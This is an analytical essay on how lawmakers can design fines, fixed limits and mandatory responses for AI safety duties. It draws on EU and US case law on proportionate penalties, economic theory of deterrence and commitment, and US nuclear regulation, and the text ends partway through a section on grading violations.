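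A lower penalty for reported breaches can encourage companies to report them even when the law already requires it, though critics can also ask why a company should be rewarded for doing what the law requires. SB 53 obliges large developers to report critical safety incidents, but a report may reveal that the developer broke its own safety framework. If the developer expects the full penalty for that, it has a reason to decide that the incident wasn't critical. A legislature can keep the duty to report absolute and avoid this problem by punishing failure to report heavily and treating the reported breach leniently, much as some aviation reporting schemes do.

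The EU's GDPR lists self-reporting among the factors for setting fines. The AI Act's list for fines on general-purpose models doesn't mention it, but the Act's reference to proportionality probably allows the Commission to reward it.

### Starting with persuasion

The lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite developed a broader theory of cooperation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They recommend that a regulator normally begin with persuasion and escalate only if the company fails to respond. They picture the options as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, officials explain the rule and discuss how to comply. The next levels are warnings, then civil and criminal penalties, and the top is the suspension or loss of the company's licence.

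The theory starts from the fact that companies have mixed motives. Some managers comply because they think they should, others only when compliance is cheaper, and the regulator can't tell in advance which kind it faces. If it starts by punishing everyone, it may turn willing companies into resentful ones that disclose as little as possible. If it relies only on persuasion, calculating companies will take advantage. If it starts gently and escalates against companies that don't cooperate, it can respond to how each one behaves. Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that persuasion depends on the threat of severe sanctions, because a company listens more carefully to a regulator that could close it down.

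Stigler had reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He compared setting a penalty to estimating a person's lasting tendency to offend from a sample of their behaviour. A first offence may be almost accidental and unlikely to recur, so a heavy penalty is unnecessary. Each further offence makes the estimate more accurate.

The European AI Office reportedly prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", following the same logic. Conditions look favourable for this approach because there are few frontier developers and the office will deal with the same ones repeatedly. But its most severe sanctions are weaker than the power to revoke a licence, since developers don't need a licence to release a model.

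Gradual escalation is risky because companies can do harm before the regulator escalates. If the first detected breach brings only a warning and the regulator detects 50% of breaches, a company can break the rule twice, on average, before it is warned. At a detection rate of 10%, it can break the rule ten times. This may be tolerable for late paperwork, but if any one of those breaches could cause a catastrophe, the regulator may never get the chance to impose a stronger penalty.

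A regulator can skip the lower levels when it sees an urgent danger, for instance with a British prohibition notice or the Commission's interim measures. But it has to recognise the danger in time, and officials who have spent months in friendly discussions may be slow to do so. Field studies of penalties have tested whether persuasion produces more compliance than punishment, with mixed success.

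### European limits on penalties

The legal argument applies even to a legislature that finds the economic argument unconvincing. Article 49(3) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that "the severity of penalties must not be disproportionate to the criminal offence". The Charter binds EU institutions, and national governments when they implement EU law.

The article covers more than criminal convictions. In *Tot Poenae Quot Delicta?*, a survey of the case law on administrative fines, Fädler (2025) explains that judges decide whether a penalty is criminal by looking at how national law classifies the offence, the nature of the offence and how severe a penalty the offender risks. An administrative fine can therefore count as criminal under the article. The AI Act's fines probably would, because they can reach hundreds of millions of euros.

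Judges then compare the penalty with the seriousness of the breach. Fädler finds that they consider the offender's profit, degree of fault and past offences, and how hard the offence is to detect. The last factor matches Becker's reasoning that a low chance of detection calls for a higher fine. Judges also tend to treat breaches of reporting or record-keeping duties as less serious than breaches of the rules those duties support, although this is only a rough guide.

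Their decisions treat strict liability and flat fines differently. In *Urbán*, the case of the missing odometer reading, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted strict liability and rejected the flat fine in separate answers. The Hungarian statute had allowed fines of 50,000 to 800,000 forints, but the government's decree fixed a single figure.

The judges in *Urbán* also explained that a driver who cannot produce any record sheets commits a graver breach than one who uses dirty or damaged sheets, because inspectors are left without any records to check. A similar distinction would help an AI regulator. A developer that files its test results with a missing date has broken a rule, but withholding the results is more serious because it prevents the regulator from doing its job.

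*Euro-Team*, decided in 2017, concerned another fixed Hungarian fine. The Budapest Business Journal's *EU court rules motorway fines violate principle of proportionality* reports that a lorry driver missed his exit because of a navigation error and drove another five kilometres on a motorway for which he had not paid the toll. The fine was about 150,000 forints. As before, the judges accepted liability without fault but held that a flat fine of that size for every breach was disproportionate.

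Even when liability doesn't require fault, fault may affect the size of the penalty. Fädler cites *Euro-Team* among the cases in which judges treated the degree of culpability as part of an offence's gravity. A driver who makes an honest navigation error can still be liable, but he should pay less.

*NE* (2022) is about what happens when a government keeps a disproportionate penalty in law. An Austrian authority fined the representative of a Slovak company €54,000 for failing to keep and provide records on workers the company had sent to Austria, according to *Posting of workers* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment. Austrian law set a high minimum fine for each worker, put no limit on the total, and added a 20% charge for court costs if an appeal failed. The Court had already found this combination disproportionate in 2019, but Austria hadn't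 changed the law.

The EU Court of Justice held that the directive's requirement of proportionate penalties has direct effect, which means that people can rely on it in a national court even if their own legislature has ignored it. eucrim's *Case C-384/17* notes that this reversed the court's 2018 position. However, a national judge may set aside only as much of the law as makes the penalty disproportionate. The offender still has to pay a fine that is effective and dissuasive.

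*NE* matters for drafting fixed fines for AI, although it did not concern strict liability. A national court that thinks a fine excessive can reduce it without waiting for the legislature, and the duty behind the fine still applies. Setting penalties too high is therefore less risky than a legislature might fear, but the legislature loses the certainty that makes flat fines attractive.

### When fixed amounts survive

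Later rulings confirm that judges are suspicious of fixed amounts. Fakti's *The fines imposed by API for unpaid tolls are illegal* (2024) reports a decision against Bulgaria's fixed penalties for unpaid road tolls. Law and Pluralism's *Beach and bar management EOOD v. National Revenue Agency (Bulgaria)* (2025) summarises a July 2025 ruling against tax penalties with high minimums that a national judge could not adjust to the seriousness of the breach.

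But they still allow some rules that limit an official's choice. Fädler finds that a penalty can ignore some individual circumstances for administrative efficiency or general deterrence, particularly if the offence is minor. A small fixed fine for filing a report late would fit this exception well, but a large fixed fine for a grave breach would fit it less well.

A fixed rate may be safer than a fixed sum. PwC's *ECJ confirms customs fine corresponding to 50% of the shortfall* describes a Hungarian case in which the European Court of Justice accepted a fine of half the customs duty that a company had failed to pay. Officials didn't choose the rate, but the fine grew with the unpaid duty. In November 2025, a Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice about a less flexible formula, in which a toll fine depends only on the vehicle's category and the number of unauthorised uses of the road (Court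 of Justice of the European Union, *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Győri Törvényszék (Hungary)*, 2026).

Lawmakers could write a similar formula for AI, but they would have to base it on the right quantity. A fine set at a fixed percentage of turnover rises with the size of the company, regardless of what it did wrong. A fine for each day that a developer sold a model without a required test would be more proportionate to the violation.

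Separate fines could add up to a disproportionate total if a company broke the same AI rule in many models or for millions of users. Fädler contrasts two Austrian cases. In *Maksimovic*, the authorities imposed separate fines, totalling millions of euros, over missing records and permits for 217 workers on one building site. The judges found the system disproportionate. In a case about illegal gaming machines, they accepted a minimum fine for each machine because the offence itself could seriously harm society. Fädler criticises *Maksimovic* for treating record-keeping duties as mere formalities, since they may protect something important.

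These cases also bear on the objection that grading AI penalties by gravity would reward luck. In *Urbán*, the judges emphasised that the missing figure had not affected road safety. If a court looked at AI breaches in the same way, a developer that skipped its tests and caused no harm would pay much less than one whose untested model did, although both took the same risk. Where the risk is a rare catastrophe, almost every offender would receive the lower penalty.

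The gaming-machine case suggests that EU law doesn't require this. The judges considered the harm the offence could cause, and Fädler reads the case law to mean that legislatures should consider an offence's potential severity when they set penalties. An AI law could grade fines by the danger a developer created or ignored, and give the developer little credit for a harmless outcome. The fine for the nine-day gap would still be small if the remaining test was minor, but perhaps not if it was the only test of whether the model would help with biological weapons.

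### Can a blameless company be fined?

*Urbán* allows penalties without fault, while *Deutsche Wohnen* allows GDPR fines only for intentional or negligent infringements. The difference comes from the legislation. In *Urbán*, EU law had left the choice of penalties to national governments, so the judges asked only whether strict liability was proportionate. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, the judges interpreted the GDPR's own rules on fines and concluded that they did not let national governments drop the fault requirement.

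*Deutsche Wohnen* therefore shows that judges may read a fault requirement into a law that doesn't clearly exclude one, though it doesn't ban strict liability in general. This fault requirement is fairly easy to meet. A company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, even if it didn't realise that it was breaking the GDPR, and the authority doesn't have to prove that senior managers knew.

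The AI Act explicitly requires fault before the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model, so the EU would have to amend the Act to allow fines against blameless developers.

### The American test

American constitutional law also limits fixed penalties, but less strictly. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man tried to fly out of Los Angeles with $357,144 in cash without reporting it, although the law required travellers to declare sums above $10,000. The money was lawful and he meant to repay a debt with it, but federal law required him to forfeit all of it.

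The Supreme Court held, five to four, that this would violate the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. A punitive forfeiture is unconstitutional if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence. The majority noted that the sentencing guidelines set a maximum fine of $5,000 for his conduct, and that he had harmed the government only by depriving it of information. The offence required wilfulness, so the case did not test strict liability.

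The word "grossly" gives legislatures considerable freedom. The majority declined to require strict proportionality, partly because it thought legislatures should make the first judgement about punishment. European judges ask whether a lighter penalty would have worked, which is a much harder test for a flat fine to pass.

Developers might use *Bajakajian* to argue that failing to report is a minor offence, since it too deprives the government only of information. The comparison would be weak if the missing report concerned a model that had escaped its developer's control, because officials might have been able to reduce the danger if they had known about it. The traveller in *Bajakajian* failed to report money he was taking to pay a lawful debt. It is also uncertain whether companies can rely on the Eighth Amendment at all, because the Supreme Court expressly left that question open in 1989.

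### What lawmakers can still do

These rulings concern penalties, so they do not prevent a legislature from making an AI safety duty absolute. It can forbid release until every listed test is complete, with no exception for cost or effort. In Europe, it can also impose liability without fault if it says so clearly and the duty is precise and serves an important public interest. A duty to submit specified results before release would fit *Urbán* better than a duty to do whatever the state of the art requires, because a developer can know in advance exactly what to submit.

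European lawmakers have the least freedom in setting the amount of the fine. The safest design is a range with a high ceiling, so that the regulator can impose a severe fine for a grave breach. A high minimum is riskier, but the gaming-machine case suggests that it could survive if the offence covered only dangerous conduct, such as releasing a frontier model without any of the required tests. A single fixed sum for that offence would be riskier still.

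A mandatory withdrawal order, which keeps a dangerous model off the market until its developer fixes it, serves to prevent harm, and the rulings on fines don't directly govern it. The general principle of proportionality still does, so lawmakers would have to show that a milder measure would not be enough. If the withdrawal is partly a punishment, the Bulgarian tax case is also relevant. Law and Pluralism reports that the authorities in that case could both fine a business and seal its premises for the same offence in separate, uncoordinated proceedings, which the judges held to be incompatible with EU law. A statute that automatically bans a model and also fines its developer should therefore coordinate the two.

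American states have more room to set fixed penalties, but a penalty that passes the constitutional test can fail the economic one. A flat penalty of $1 million for each untested release would probably survive a challenge from a company that earns billions, because it is hard to call that sum grossly disproportional to the risk. By Becker's condition, even if the state caught every breach, the penalty would deter that company only if the release was worth less than $1 million to it.

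## Why make some requirements absolute?

However high lawmakers set a fine, it cannot take more from a company than the company owns. The harm from some AI risks may exceed that amount, which is one reason to forbid certain conduct outright instead of relying on fines to deter it. Other reasons include how sharply the danger rises, how regulators behave under pressure, how organisations get used to exceptions, and how much work it takes to decide every case separately.

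### Harms larger than the company

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" if it can't pay what it owes after losing a case. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how this affects behaviour before any accident. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability like one that creates $30,000, since either would take everything. The paper also gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets considering a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on safety.

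Frontier developers are far richer than that utility, but they might also do far more harm. Suppose a developer with $300 billion in assets can gain $500 million by taking a shortcut in its safety work, and the shortcut has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm.

| | For society | For the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the shortcut | $500 million | $500 million |
| Loss if the disaster happens | $1 trillion | $300 billion |
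| Expected loss | $1 billion | $300 million |
| Net result | −$500 million | +$200 million |

The developer takes the shortcut even if a court would certainly award full damages. Liability would deter the developer only if it had more than $500 billion to lose.

Strict liability doesn't solve this, and Shavell shows that it can work less well than a fault-based rule. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 with full testing and 2 in 1,000 without it. Under strict liability, full testing cuts the developer's expected payment from $600 million to $300 million. That saving is less than the $500 million the tests cost, so the developer skips them. Under a fault-based rule, a developer that tests fully owes nothing, so testing saves it the whole $600 million and is worth the cost. A company has a stronger incentive to take precautions when doing so frees it from liability, provided that the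 court can tell what full testing involves.

Governments could instead require developers to insure against the whole loss. Insurers will charge careless companies more if they can observe how careful each company is, but if they can't, a fully insured company has little reason to be careful. Governments could also require companies to hold a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005) also notes, in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, that such a rule may exclude companies whose activities are worthwhile. Neither remedy suits a trillion-dollar harm, because an insurer would need a trillion dollars to pay the claim, and a rule that demanded such assets would exclude the developer in the example.

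Shavell's other remedies include criminal penalties, since prison can deter people who have no more money to lose, and direct safety regulation. Regulation works well if companies must take precautions before they start, but the regulator has to know which precautions to require.

This is a good reason to act before the harm occurs, but it doesn't show that the duty must be absolute. A regulator could fine the developer for taking the shortcut, whether or not a disaster followed. If it detected half of all shortcuts, a fine of slightly more than $1 billion would make the expected penalty larger than the $500 million gain, and a company with $300 billion could pay it. The EU's ceiling of 3% of turnover would be too low for a developer with $20 billion in turnover, but the legislature could raise the ceiling.

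If a developer would gain $500 million by skipping a safety test, and a disaster would cause $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm exceeds the benefit only if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 2,000. Under a qualified duty, the developer could argue that the chance was 1 in 10,000, and a regulator might be unable to prove otherwise. A legislature can avoid this argument by requiring the test in every case, though the test will sometimes not be worth its cost.

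### When damage rises steeply

*Prices vs. Quantities*, a 1974 economics paper by Weitzman, offers a more general way to compare fixed limits with charges. Weitzman imagines an authority that wants the right amount of something, such as clean air, but doesn't know exactly what it costs to produce. The authority can order a fixed quantity, or set a price and let producers respond. If it knew every cost and benefit, both methods would give the same result. When costs differ from its estimate, the quantity stays constant under an order but can change under a price.

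Suppose a regulator thinks 100 days of safety testing is ideal for a certain model, because the hundredth day costs €10,000 and is worth €10,000 in reduced risk. Around that point, each day costs €1,000 more than the day before. The regulator can require 100 days, or charge the developer €10,000 for each day it skips. Testing then turns out to cost €5,000 a day more than expected. The developer still completes all 100 days under the requirement, but under the charge it stops after 95, because another day of testing would cost more than the charge for skipping it.

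| How quickly the value of an extra day falls | New ideal | Loss under the requirement | Loss under the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly, by €250 a day | 96 days | €10,000 | €625 |
| Steeply, by €4,000 a day | 99 days | €2,500 | €40,000 |

If the value falls slowly, five missing days matter little and the charge does better. If it falls steeply, the same five days were worth far more than they cost, and the requirement does better. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of prices over quantities is

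Δ = σ² × (*B″* + *C″*) ÷ 2(*C″*)²

Here σ² measures how wrong the authority's cost estimate is likely to be, *C″* is how fast the cost of an extra unit rises, and *B″*, a negative number, is how fast its benefit falls. The fixed quantity is better whenever the benefit of an extra unit falls faster than its cost rises. Weitzman's examples include the level of pollution that just makes a river unfit for swimming, and an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Too few aircraft would be a disaster, so nobody would rely on a price to bring in enough of them.

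Some AI dangers may work this way. A developer's security either keeps thieves from copying a model's weights or it doesn't, and once the weights are public the developer can't recall them. Weitzman finds that prices gain an advantage when many producers have different costs, because a price leads the producers with the lowest costs to supply most of the output. This advantage matters less for frontier AI, which has few developers.

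Regulators rarely know how much testing is needed to avoid a sharp rise in AI risk. If the threshold could be anywhere between 50 and 150 days, each extra day in that range reduces expected risk by about the same amount, even though actual risk changes sharply at the threshold. This uncertainty weakens the case for a fixed requirement, which is strongest where engineers can locate the threshold fairly precisely.

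Weitzman also assumes that producers obey the order. If the only consequence of breaking the limit is a small fine, a developer can treat it as a fee and carry on. A legislature that wants a true limit therefore needs a sanction that stops the conduct, such as requiring the developer to withdraw the model.

### Pressure to forgive

A regulator with the power to withdraw a model may not use that power when the time comes. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using the example of a flood plain where nobody should build houses. If people believed the government would never pay for flood defences there, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, the government's best choice will be to protect them, so they build there and the government pays for the dams.

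A frontier model could create the same problem as those houses. Suppose a developer skips a compulsory test that would have cost €50 million. By the time the regulator finds out, hospitals and businesses depend on the model. Withdrawing it would cost them €2 billion, while leaving it in use carries an expected harm of €500 million. A sensible regulator leaves it in use. The developer can foresee this, so it skips the test. If withdrawal had been certain, the developer would have spent the €50 million, and neither larger cost would have arisen.

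In Kydland and Prescott's notation, a company's early decision *x*₁ depends on the later policy π₂ that it expects. A policymaker who chooses π₂ after that decision must take *x*₁ as given, and so leaves out ∂*x*₁/∂π₂, the effect of the expected policy on *x*₁. Even if the policymaker is firm and honest and makes the best decision at each moment, the overall result is worse than under a binding rule.

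Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. They also recommend making the rules slow to change except in emergencies, for example by having new rules take effect only after a two-year delay.

This supports a mandatory response more than it supports an absolute obligation, and it doesn't require the same response to every breach. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that a rule can set different responses in advance for different circumstances. A statute could set graded responses that officials have no power to waive: a warning for a late test, a fixed daily fine while the test is missing, and withdrawal of the model if it exceeds a stated danger level.

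A commitment is also weaker when the body that can revise it is willing to do so. The European Union had practical reasons for postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties, but a company that had spent heavily to meet the original date may be slower to prepare for the next one.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Commitments are even weaker when the company that made them can change them alone. In 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pledged in its new Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the dangers of its models. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the pledge conditional. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published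 safety roadmaps and risk reports.

Anthropic reasoned that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe if less careful developers carried on and set the pace. Critics feared that without fixed points at which the company had to stop, danger could grow gradually and never trigger a halt. Transformer, an AI policy publication, titled its report *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

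The change fits Kydland and Prescott's account. A promise to pause was easy to make while the dangerous models were hypothetical, but it became hard to keep once competitors were close. Under the new condition, the company also does not have to pause in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. But Anthropic has a serious argument that if a pause merely moves customers and researchers to a rival with weaker safeguards, keeping the promise could increase the total risk.

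That argument is much weaker against a law that binds every developer, since no domestic competitor could gain from one company's pause, though companies beyond the law's reach still could. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, had warned that self-regulation was unlikely to be sufficient. Anthropic's revision is evidence for that view, though it concerns one company and one promise.

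### Exceptions that become normal

Organisations can also lose their caution without deciding to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal.

Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. They analysed the damage and concluded that the risk was acceptable, and the flights continued. Every safe return made the next case of damage look more ordinary. In 1985 NASA made the joint a formal constraint on launches, but its managers then waived the constraint for flight after flight. Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance. She found that the managers were mostly following NASA's procedures rather than knowingly breaking them.

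A regulator that judges each AI breach separately could drift in the same way. If it excuses a developer for launching a model nine days before its last test is complete, the next developer can cite that case to defend a twelve-day gap. Each safe launch makes the test seem less urgent, even though safe launches are weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If every early launch carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, 20 launches in a row would end safely 98% of the time. At 1 in 100, they would still end safely 82% of the time, so the regulator would probably see the same spotless record in both cases.

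An absolute rule makes the first exception harder to grant, which makes the second harder too. The Challenger case shows two limits of such rules. First, NASA already had a formal constraint, but managers could waive it, so a strict rule needs strict control over waivers. Second, the night before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised against flying below 53°F, the lowest temperature of any previous flight. A rule against cold launches would have saved the crew, but nobody had understood how much the cold mattered early enough to write one.

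Strict rules can encourage drift if they forbid too much. Staff who see colleagues break a pointless rule every week without harm may stop taking the important rules seriously.

### The cost of deciding case by case

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers settle before people act, from standards, whose content a court or regulator supplies afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive safely is a standard. Rules generally take more work to write, because lawmakers must work out the right answer in advance. They take less work to apply, and people can more easily find out what the law requires. Rules are therefore usually better when the same situation occurs often.

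Suppose a detailed testing rule costs €10 million to develop and €100,000 to apply to each model, while a general duty to test appropriately costs €1 million to write and another €1 million per model in arguments between experts and lawyers. The rule is cheaper once it has covered more than ten models. A rule for spam filters or recruitment software would quickly cover that many. A rule for frontier models might not, especially if new science made it obsolete after a year and the regulator had to spend another €10 million on a replacement.

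Rules about dangerous capabilities are hard to write in advance because, as Anderljung and colleagues noted, these capabilities can arise unexpectedly. They wanted a process for setting standards that allowed rapid revision. A fixed list of tests may omit a serious new danger and still require tests for one that researchers have since ruled out. The Delaney clause, an American ban on food additives that cause cancer in animals, became the best-known example of a rigid rule made outdated by scientific advances.

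Some AI requirements don't depend on such uncertain science. Developers have to report incidents, keep records and give inspectors access for every model, and the discovery of a new capability doesn't change what counts as a late report. By Kaplow's reasoning, fixed rules suit these duties much better than they suit a duty to reduce a poorly understood risk to a particular level.

Kaplow's distinction differs from the one between absolute and qualified duties. A law can impose an absolute duty on developers to keep model weights secure, whatever the cost, and still leave a court to decide later what "secure" means. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) also separates how precise a rule is from when its content is decided. Lawmakers can write detailed exceptions into a rule in advance, as the European Union did for police facial recognition. The rule then forbids fewer harmless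 acts, but companies have more wording to exploit.

### When a rule is too harsh to use

Officials may fear a mandatory shutdown as much as developers do. If the law automatically withdraws a model that millions of people use because one test is missing, an official who discovers the gap has a strong reason not to classify it as a breach. Officials then exercise the discretion that lawmakers removed from the penalty stage during the investigation instead, where outsiders can't see it as easily.

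This can make a harsh rule deter less than a mild one. A shutdown that costs a developer €100 million deters less than a €10 million fine if officials order the shutdown less than one-tenth as often. Harsh penalties also weaken marginal deterrence, as a large flat fine does.

Kydland and Prescott's theory suggests a partial answer, since simple rules make it obvious when an official fails to follow them. A law could require the regulator to publish the test results that trigger a shutdown, so that journalists and competitors would notice if no shutdown followed. Lawmakers could also reserve the mandatory response for a few grave conditions, which officials would be less tempted to ignore. In the flood-plain case, a ban on building is easier to enforce than a refusal to rescue people who have already built. Likewise, an official needs much less courage to block a model's release until the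 tests are complete than to withdraw it from millions of users.

### If compliance becomes cheap

Many objections to absolute duties are about cost, which AI itself may lower. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, predict that AI systems will take over much of the work that regulation creates. These systems could search other models for weaknesses, run safety evaluations, watch for security incidents and draft reports to regulators. The two place themselves on opposite sides of the debate about how heavily to regulate AI, so their agreement makes the prediction somewhat more credible.

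Cheaper compliance would make shortcuts less tempting. In the earlier example, the developer gained $500 million from a shortcut and faced an expected liability of $300 million. If quick, cheap automated testing reduced that gain to $200 million, the same liability would deter the developer, even though its assets would still fall far short of the possible harm.

Automation would not remove every compliance burden. O'Keefe and Frazier point out that some evaluations need human participants, and that an AI agent can't physically guard a data centre. Automation also can't shorten a delay that the law imposes, such as a six-month wait before a developer may distribute a model's weights.

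They propose "automatability triggers", which would bring a rule into force only when software could handle most of the compliance work. Their sample law would penalise the unauthorised export of certain models that make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test for such models existed. The test would have to be available to every company covered by the law for at most $10,000 per model, and have false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each.

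Even with a test that accurate, an absolute ban would catch many harmless models. If 10 models in every 1,000 were dangerous and both error rates were 1%, the test would correctly flag about ten dangerous models and wrongly flag about ten harmless ones. The sample law allows for this by requiring a summary that people can review. That review makes the rule more accurate but brings back some of the cost and judgement that automation was supposed to remove.

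The greater risk is that dangerous capabilities could arrive before the tools that make compliance cheap, as O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge. The law would then not yet be in effect when it was needed. They also warn that someone could use an automated pathogen test as a training signal to build the kind of model it was meant to detect. Delaying a duty until compliance is cheap makes most sense when the duty's main drawback is paperwork. When the harm could be irreversible, such a delay puts the cost of compliance ahead of the risk, and absolute obligations exist to prevent that.

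## How do nuclear regulators combine fixed limits and graded penalties?

American nuclear law imposes an absolute obligation by barring the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and radioactive materials, from weighing cost against a basic level of safety. The NRC has much more discretion over fines, and it proposed none against a reactor operator in 2025.

### A level of safety that ignores cost

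The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided whether cost could affect what adequate protection requires. The case concerned backfits, which are changes the NRC orders at plants it has already licensed.

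After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, a presidential commission complained that the NRC's rule on backfits, or changes to existing plants, had not led the agency to consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. Other critics said that NRC staff ordered expensive changes indiscriminately. In 1985 the NRC adopted a new rule that allowed a backfit only if it substantially increased protection and the increase justified the cost. The rule made exceptions for changes needed to comply with existing requirements or to avoid "undue risk", the NRC's other term for a lack of adequate protection. But a statement published with the rule kept the cost test for any new view of what counted as undue risk, so the NRC would have ignored cost when enforcing its existing standard but considered it when deciding whether to raise that standard.

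The judges struck the rule down. They held that the NRC must decide what adequate protection requires and then impose it on every plant, without considering cost at either step. The NRC may also demand improvements beyond that level, and it may weigh their costs against their benefits. Suppose a $50 million pump would prevent only $10 million of expected harm. The operator must still install it if adequate protection requires it. If the plant is already adequately safe, the NRC can decide that the pump isn't worth the money.

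The NRC issued a clearer rule in 1988, and ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989), a summary in a legal journal, reports that the same court upheld it. According to the NRC, the revised rule bars it from considering cost when it ensures, defines or redefines adequate protection, or when it makes plants comply with existing requirements. Cost can still be a factor in choosing between two solutions that are good enough.

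The Atomic Energy Act doesn't say how much protection is adequate. The judges remarked that adequate protection "is not absolute protection", and left the level to the NRC. Officials may not consider cost when they set that level, but they could still do so quietly by classifying an expensive improvement as more than adequate protection requires. Even so, the ruling stops an American reactor operator from arguing that adequate protection would be too expensive. A developer could make that kind of argument under the EU's AI Act, which requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable models but doesn't rule out considering cost.

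The NRC's obligation also concerns the overall level of protection, not each rule. Under its Enforcement Policy, the NRC (2025) presumes that a plant is adequately safe if it complies with all requirements. A plant that breaks a requirement isn't necessarily unsafe, and the NRC may let it keep operating if the breach adds little risk. If an unforeseen hazard appears, the NRC can also demand extra precautions from a plant that has broken no rule. The European Commission, by contrast, can impose interim measures only if there is at least an apparent breach.

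### Limits that shut down a reactor

Some reactor rules leave the operator no choice. Under a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.36, each plant's licence must include "safety limits" on measurements such as pressure and temperature. These limits protect the physical barriers that hold in radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and investigate the cause. The operator can't restart the reactor until the NRC agrees.

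The pressure limit for a typical Westinghouse pressurised-water reactor shows how much margin engineers build in. The figures are in pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure.

| Condition of the cooling system | Pressure |
|---|---|
| Normal operation | 2,235 |
| Automatic shutdown | about 2,385 |
| Design pressure | 2,485 |
| Safety limit | 2,735 |
| Test before first use | about 3,107 |

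The safety limit is 10% above the design pressure but about 12% below a pressure that the system has withstood in a test. The automatic shutdown is set to act well below the limit, so a reactor should exceed the limit only if something else has already gone badly wrong.

A reactor's safety limit combines an absolute obligation with a mandatory response. It meets Weitzman's conditions for a fixed limit because engineers know roughly where the danger begins and a gauge shows whether the reactor has reached it. An AI developer can measure a model's score on a particular test but has no comparable gauge for how close the model is to being able to help someone build a biological weapon.

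Operators have a deadline for dealing with less urgent problems. The same regulation requires "limiting conditions for operation", which specify the equipment that must work while the reactor runs. If some of it fails, the operator must shut down or follow the remedy in the licence. A plant typically has two emergency diesel generators to run its cooling pumps if the grid fails. Under the NRC's standard conditions for Westinghouse plants, an operator that loses one generator has 72 hours to repair it. If the repair takes longer, the operator must stop the nuclear reaction within 6 hours and bring the reactor to a cold shutdown within 36 hours, which is four and a half days after the generator was lost.

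An operator that meets these deadlines hasn't broken the rule, even though its plant was less safe than usual for several days. The people who wrote the rule decided in advance how long that is acceptable, so the engineer on shift doesn't have to argue about what is reasonable. Some plants are allowed to calculate a longer repair time, up to 30 days, based on their current risk, which leaves some room for judgement.

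An AI law could copy this design. It could give a developer two weeks to finish a late test and require it to suspend the model if the test still isn't done. A developer that finished nine days late would have complied. However, the 72 hours are tolerable because the plant still has a second generator. If the missing test was the only check for a danger, the developer would have had no second safeguard during those nine days.

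### Written exits

Even these limits have exceptions. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), an operator may depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if public safety needs immediate action and the operator can't immediately see a permitted action that would protect people as well. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand, and the plant must report it to the NRC as soon as practical and within an hour. The exception exists because regulators can't foresee every accident. It covers only danger to the public, so an operator can't use it to avoid the cost of a shutdown.

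The NRC can also choose not to enforce a limit temporarily, by issuing a notice of enforcement discretion. Suppose the generator repair will take 80 hours instead of the 72 allowed. Shutting down would put the reactor through a large change in power and temperature, which carries some risk, and during a heatwave it could leave the region short of electricity. The operator can ask the NRC not to enforce the shutdown for the extra eight hours. It has to explain what caused the problem, how much risk the delay adds and what it will do to compensate. The NRC can agree only if the delay is consistent with public safety, and it can still penalise the operator for any violation that created the problem.

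NRC staff must notify the commissioners in writing when a notice involves severe weather or another natural event. The NRC normally overlooks an honest mistake in an unsworn conversation, but it may act on one that a company official makes while giving significant information to support a request for a notice.

Unlike NASA's managers, who could waive their own launch constraint, a reactor operator that wants more time must persuade an outside agency, which must record its decision. This makes gradual loosening of the limit easier to see but doesn't prevent it. If the NRC granted every request for eight more hours, operators would soon plan for 80-hour repairs.

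### Grading the violation

After the NRC identifies a violation, it uses two methods to assess how significant the violation is, and then decides on a response.

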